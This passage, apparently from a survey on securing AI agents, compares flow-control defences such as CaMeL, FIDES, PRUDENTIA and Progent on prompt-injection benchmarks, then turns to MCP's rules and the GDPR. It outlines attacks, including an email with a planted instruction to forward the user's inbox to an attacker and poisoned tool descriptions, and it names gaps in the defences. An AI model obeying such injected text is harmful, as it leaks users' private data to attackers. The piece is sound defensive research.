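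*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. But Kolluri and colleagues, citing CaMeL and FIDES, put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30% for systems of this kind. *RTBAS* reports a loss of less than 2% under attack while stopping every attack that broke its policy.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a newer system, ELBA, on the 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack setting. Both resisted every attack even with policy enforcement off, so keeping untrusted text away from the planner was enough to stop them. Without its checks, FIDES allowed 13 Slack attacks because its planner can open variables. ELBA is more flexible than the original two-model design because the model that reads untrusted text can still call tools if the labels permit it.

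Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these systems because it counts only the tasks a protected agent finishes without approval, while the unprotected agent can do anything. In practice, products often make an unprotected agent ask for approval before each consequential action. Under that condition, an ordinary agent running o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their own system, PRUDENTIA.

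PRUDENTIA gives the planning model information about the labels and rules so the model can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals across its completed tasks and FIDES needed about 37, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

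Other work extends flow control to more kinds of agent. *SPA* (2026) covers agents that persist from one request to the next, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents, and *Flowsh* (2026) builds the checks into a command shell. *Flowsh* uses the same confidentiality rule, letting data leave only if all recipients are allowed to read it.

AgentDojo's attacks come from outsiders, so these results provide little evidence about oversharing. *RTBAS* includes a separate test for accidental privacy leaks and reports that its decisions were close to those of an ideal judge.

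### Progent: rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) controls tool calls without tracking where data came from. A policy consists of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email with a given sender and subject. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes adding the tools for this. A solver, which can compare two sets of rules exactly, finds that the new policy allows more than the old one, so the change needs approval. Narrowing a policy takes effect automatically, so when the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy changes to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent messages contains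 a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, but no rule allows sending email, so the software blocks the call.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

Rules can include text patterns, so a user's software could require a weather tool's location to be a city and state, even if the provider's schema is broader. It's harder to write a useful rule for free text. In the Slack example, the rule fixes the recipient but accepts any message, because nobody can list every acceptable summary in advance.

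*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that automatically generated ones depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver partly addresses the second objection, since a fooled model can't widen the policy without approval. But that protection fails if the user approves the change.

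### Where labels fall short

Labels don't limit how much data a permitted recipient gets. Dr Chen is allowed to read Maria's whole record, so the agent could send him all of it when he needs only the dose. Sending the whole record would still be oversharing under the minimum-necessary rule.

The weather call from the beginning is a harder case, because the sensitive detail came from the user's own request. FIDES treats user messages as public by default, so the cancer centre's address could go to the weather company. A developer could label the message as private, but everything the model writes would then inherit that label, and even "New York, NY" couldn't be sent to the weather company without an exception.

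Summaries also need such exceptions, which researchers call *declassification*. For example, a note confirming to Maria's employer that she is fit to travel inherits her record's label, so the employer isn't permitted to read it. PRUDENTIA deliberately has no general way to release private data. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation for a general rule, and that the user should approve the particular call.

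Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could make exceptions for answers that hold little information, such as yes or no. This makes sense for keeping out injected instructions, but it is less convincing for privacy, because a yes-or-no answer can still reveal something private, such as whether Maria has diabetes.

FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of action either. Costa and colleagues prove that it can enforce *explicit secrecy*, meaning that secret values don't flow directly into what an observer sees. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The scheduling assistant that offers Tuesday or Thursday depending on a confidential interview leaks in a similar way. A guarantee that also ruled out these leaks would largely stop an agent from calling public tools after it had read anything secret.

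Both teams assume that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, which is a more basic problem when the tools come from third parties. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning. A description written to extract the conversation would reach the planning model as trusted text. The confidentiality rule could still block the resulting call, but only if the conversation were labeled private and the tool's provider weren't a permitted reader.

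Somebody also has to supply the labels. FIDES infers an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, a sensible guess that may be wrong if someone has forwarded the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that it is also hard to decide how finely to label a model's context, where text from many sources mixes.

These weaknesses are a reason to combine labels with the argument filters described earlier. Labels can follow a medical fact through a paraphrase that a filter wouldn't recognise, while a filter can reduce a full record to a dose before it goes to the doctor. A filter could also handle some exceptions, for example by releasing only the city from a private message. Its mistakes would matter more there, because the label would no longer stop what the filter missed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends a similar layering, with labels on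 top of rules that give an agent only the access it needs.

### What MCP requires and what it advises

None of these systems is part of MCP, which mostly leaves protection to the applications that use it. In the specification of 28 July 2026, "MUST" marks a binding requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation. The table combines MCP's rules for tools with those in its *Elicitation* (2026), which covers forms that a server sends to the user.

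| Subject | Required | Advised |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | | Let a person refuse any call, and show the arguments before sending them |
| Forms | Show which server is asking, and let the user edit or decline | Make clear what the server wants and why |
| Annotations | Treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted | |
| Returned results | Servers must sanitise them | Clients should check them before the model reads them |

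A client can therefore comply with the specification while sending arguments that the user never sees. The rule for forms is stricter, but a provider can avoid it by returning an error message that the model answers by itself.

Servers may not use forms to request passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. The specification defines "sensitive information" here as secrets that give access or authorise transactions, so a diagnosis is not covered. Servers may ask for names and email addresses, but users have the right to decline.

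MCP's general principles are worded much more strongly, but they aren't binding by the document's own terms. The Model Context Protocol's overview says that hosts must obtain explicit consent before exposing user data to servers or invoking any tool, and must not send resource data elsewhere without consent. These sentences use a lower-case "must", and the same document says that such words are binding only in capitals. It also says that the protocol can't enforce the principles. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), contained them too, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to them.

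The binding rule on trust covers *annotations*, which are optional labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". It doesn't explicitly cover ordinary tool descriptions, where most tool poisoning happens. The overview says that descriptions of a tool's behaviour should be treated as untrusted unless the server is trusted, but this "should" is again in lower case, so it isn't binding.

In a post about annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) warn that servers can lie in annotations and that annotations don't enforce anything. In practice, most clients trust a tool simply because the user installed it. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, which could help supply the labels that flow control needs. A client would still have to decide whether to believe the labels a provider gives its own tool.

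### Do approval prompts work?

Flow control, Progent and MCP all fall back on the user's approval, which the evidence suggests is unreliable. In the studies described earlier, Claude Code users approved almost every permission request, most paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through, and many people liked an agent's message that leaked information at least as much as their own. These studies measured choices, so they don't show whether people failed to read the text or read it and missed the problem.

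Research on flow control also leaves this question open. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals each system would need and assumed users would answer correctly. They cite older work on *confirmation fatigue*, in which people who see frequent warnings start approving them without thinking, but they didn't test users.

Their results still help, because halving the number of prompts should let people give each one more attention. Labels could also make the prompts easier to understand. The software could warn Maria that the note in a courier call uses her pharmacy data and that the courier isn't a permitted reader, instead of showing her the call's raw arguments. Kolluri and colleagues suggest including labels and the origin of data in prompts, but leave the design to future work. According to the MCP maintainers, no client even shows a tool's annotations in its approval prompts.

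### The legal duty to minimise data

Data-protection law applies whether or not the user notices a leak. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The Court of Justice applied this principle when it ruled against requiring customers to give a title, such as "Monsieur" or "Madame", when buying French train tickets.

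The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data. A weather company that keeps users' full addresses has to justify keeping them even if it never asked for them. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes are exempt, but the companies that provide the agent and its tools are not. When an agent shares more of an address than a tool needs, it may be hard to divide responsibility between the agent's operator and the tool's provider.

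Article 5 of the GDPR also restricts later use, which no filter or label on the user's side can control. A company that receives an address for a forecast can't freely reuse it for an incompatible purpose, such as building a health profile. The GDPR also gives people the right to ask a company what data it holds about them, but users can use that right only if they know which companies their agent has called.
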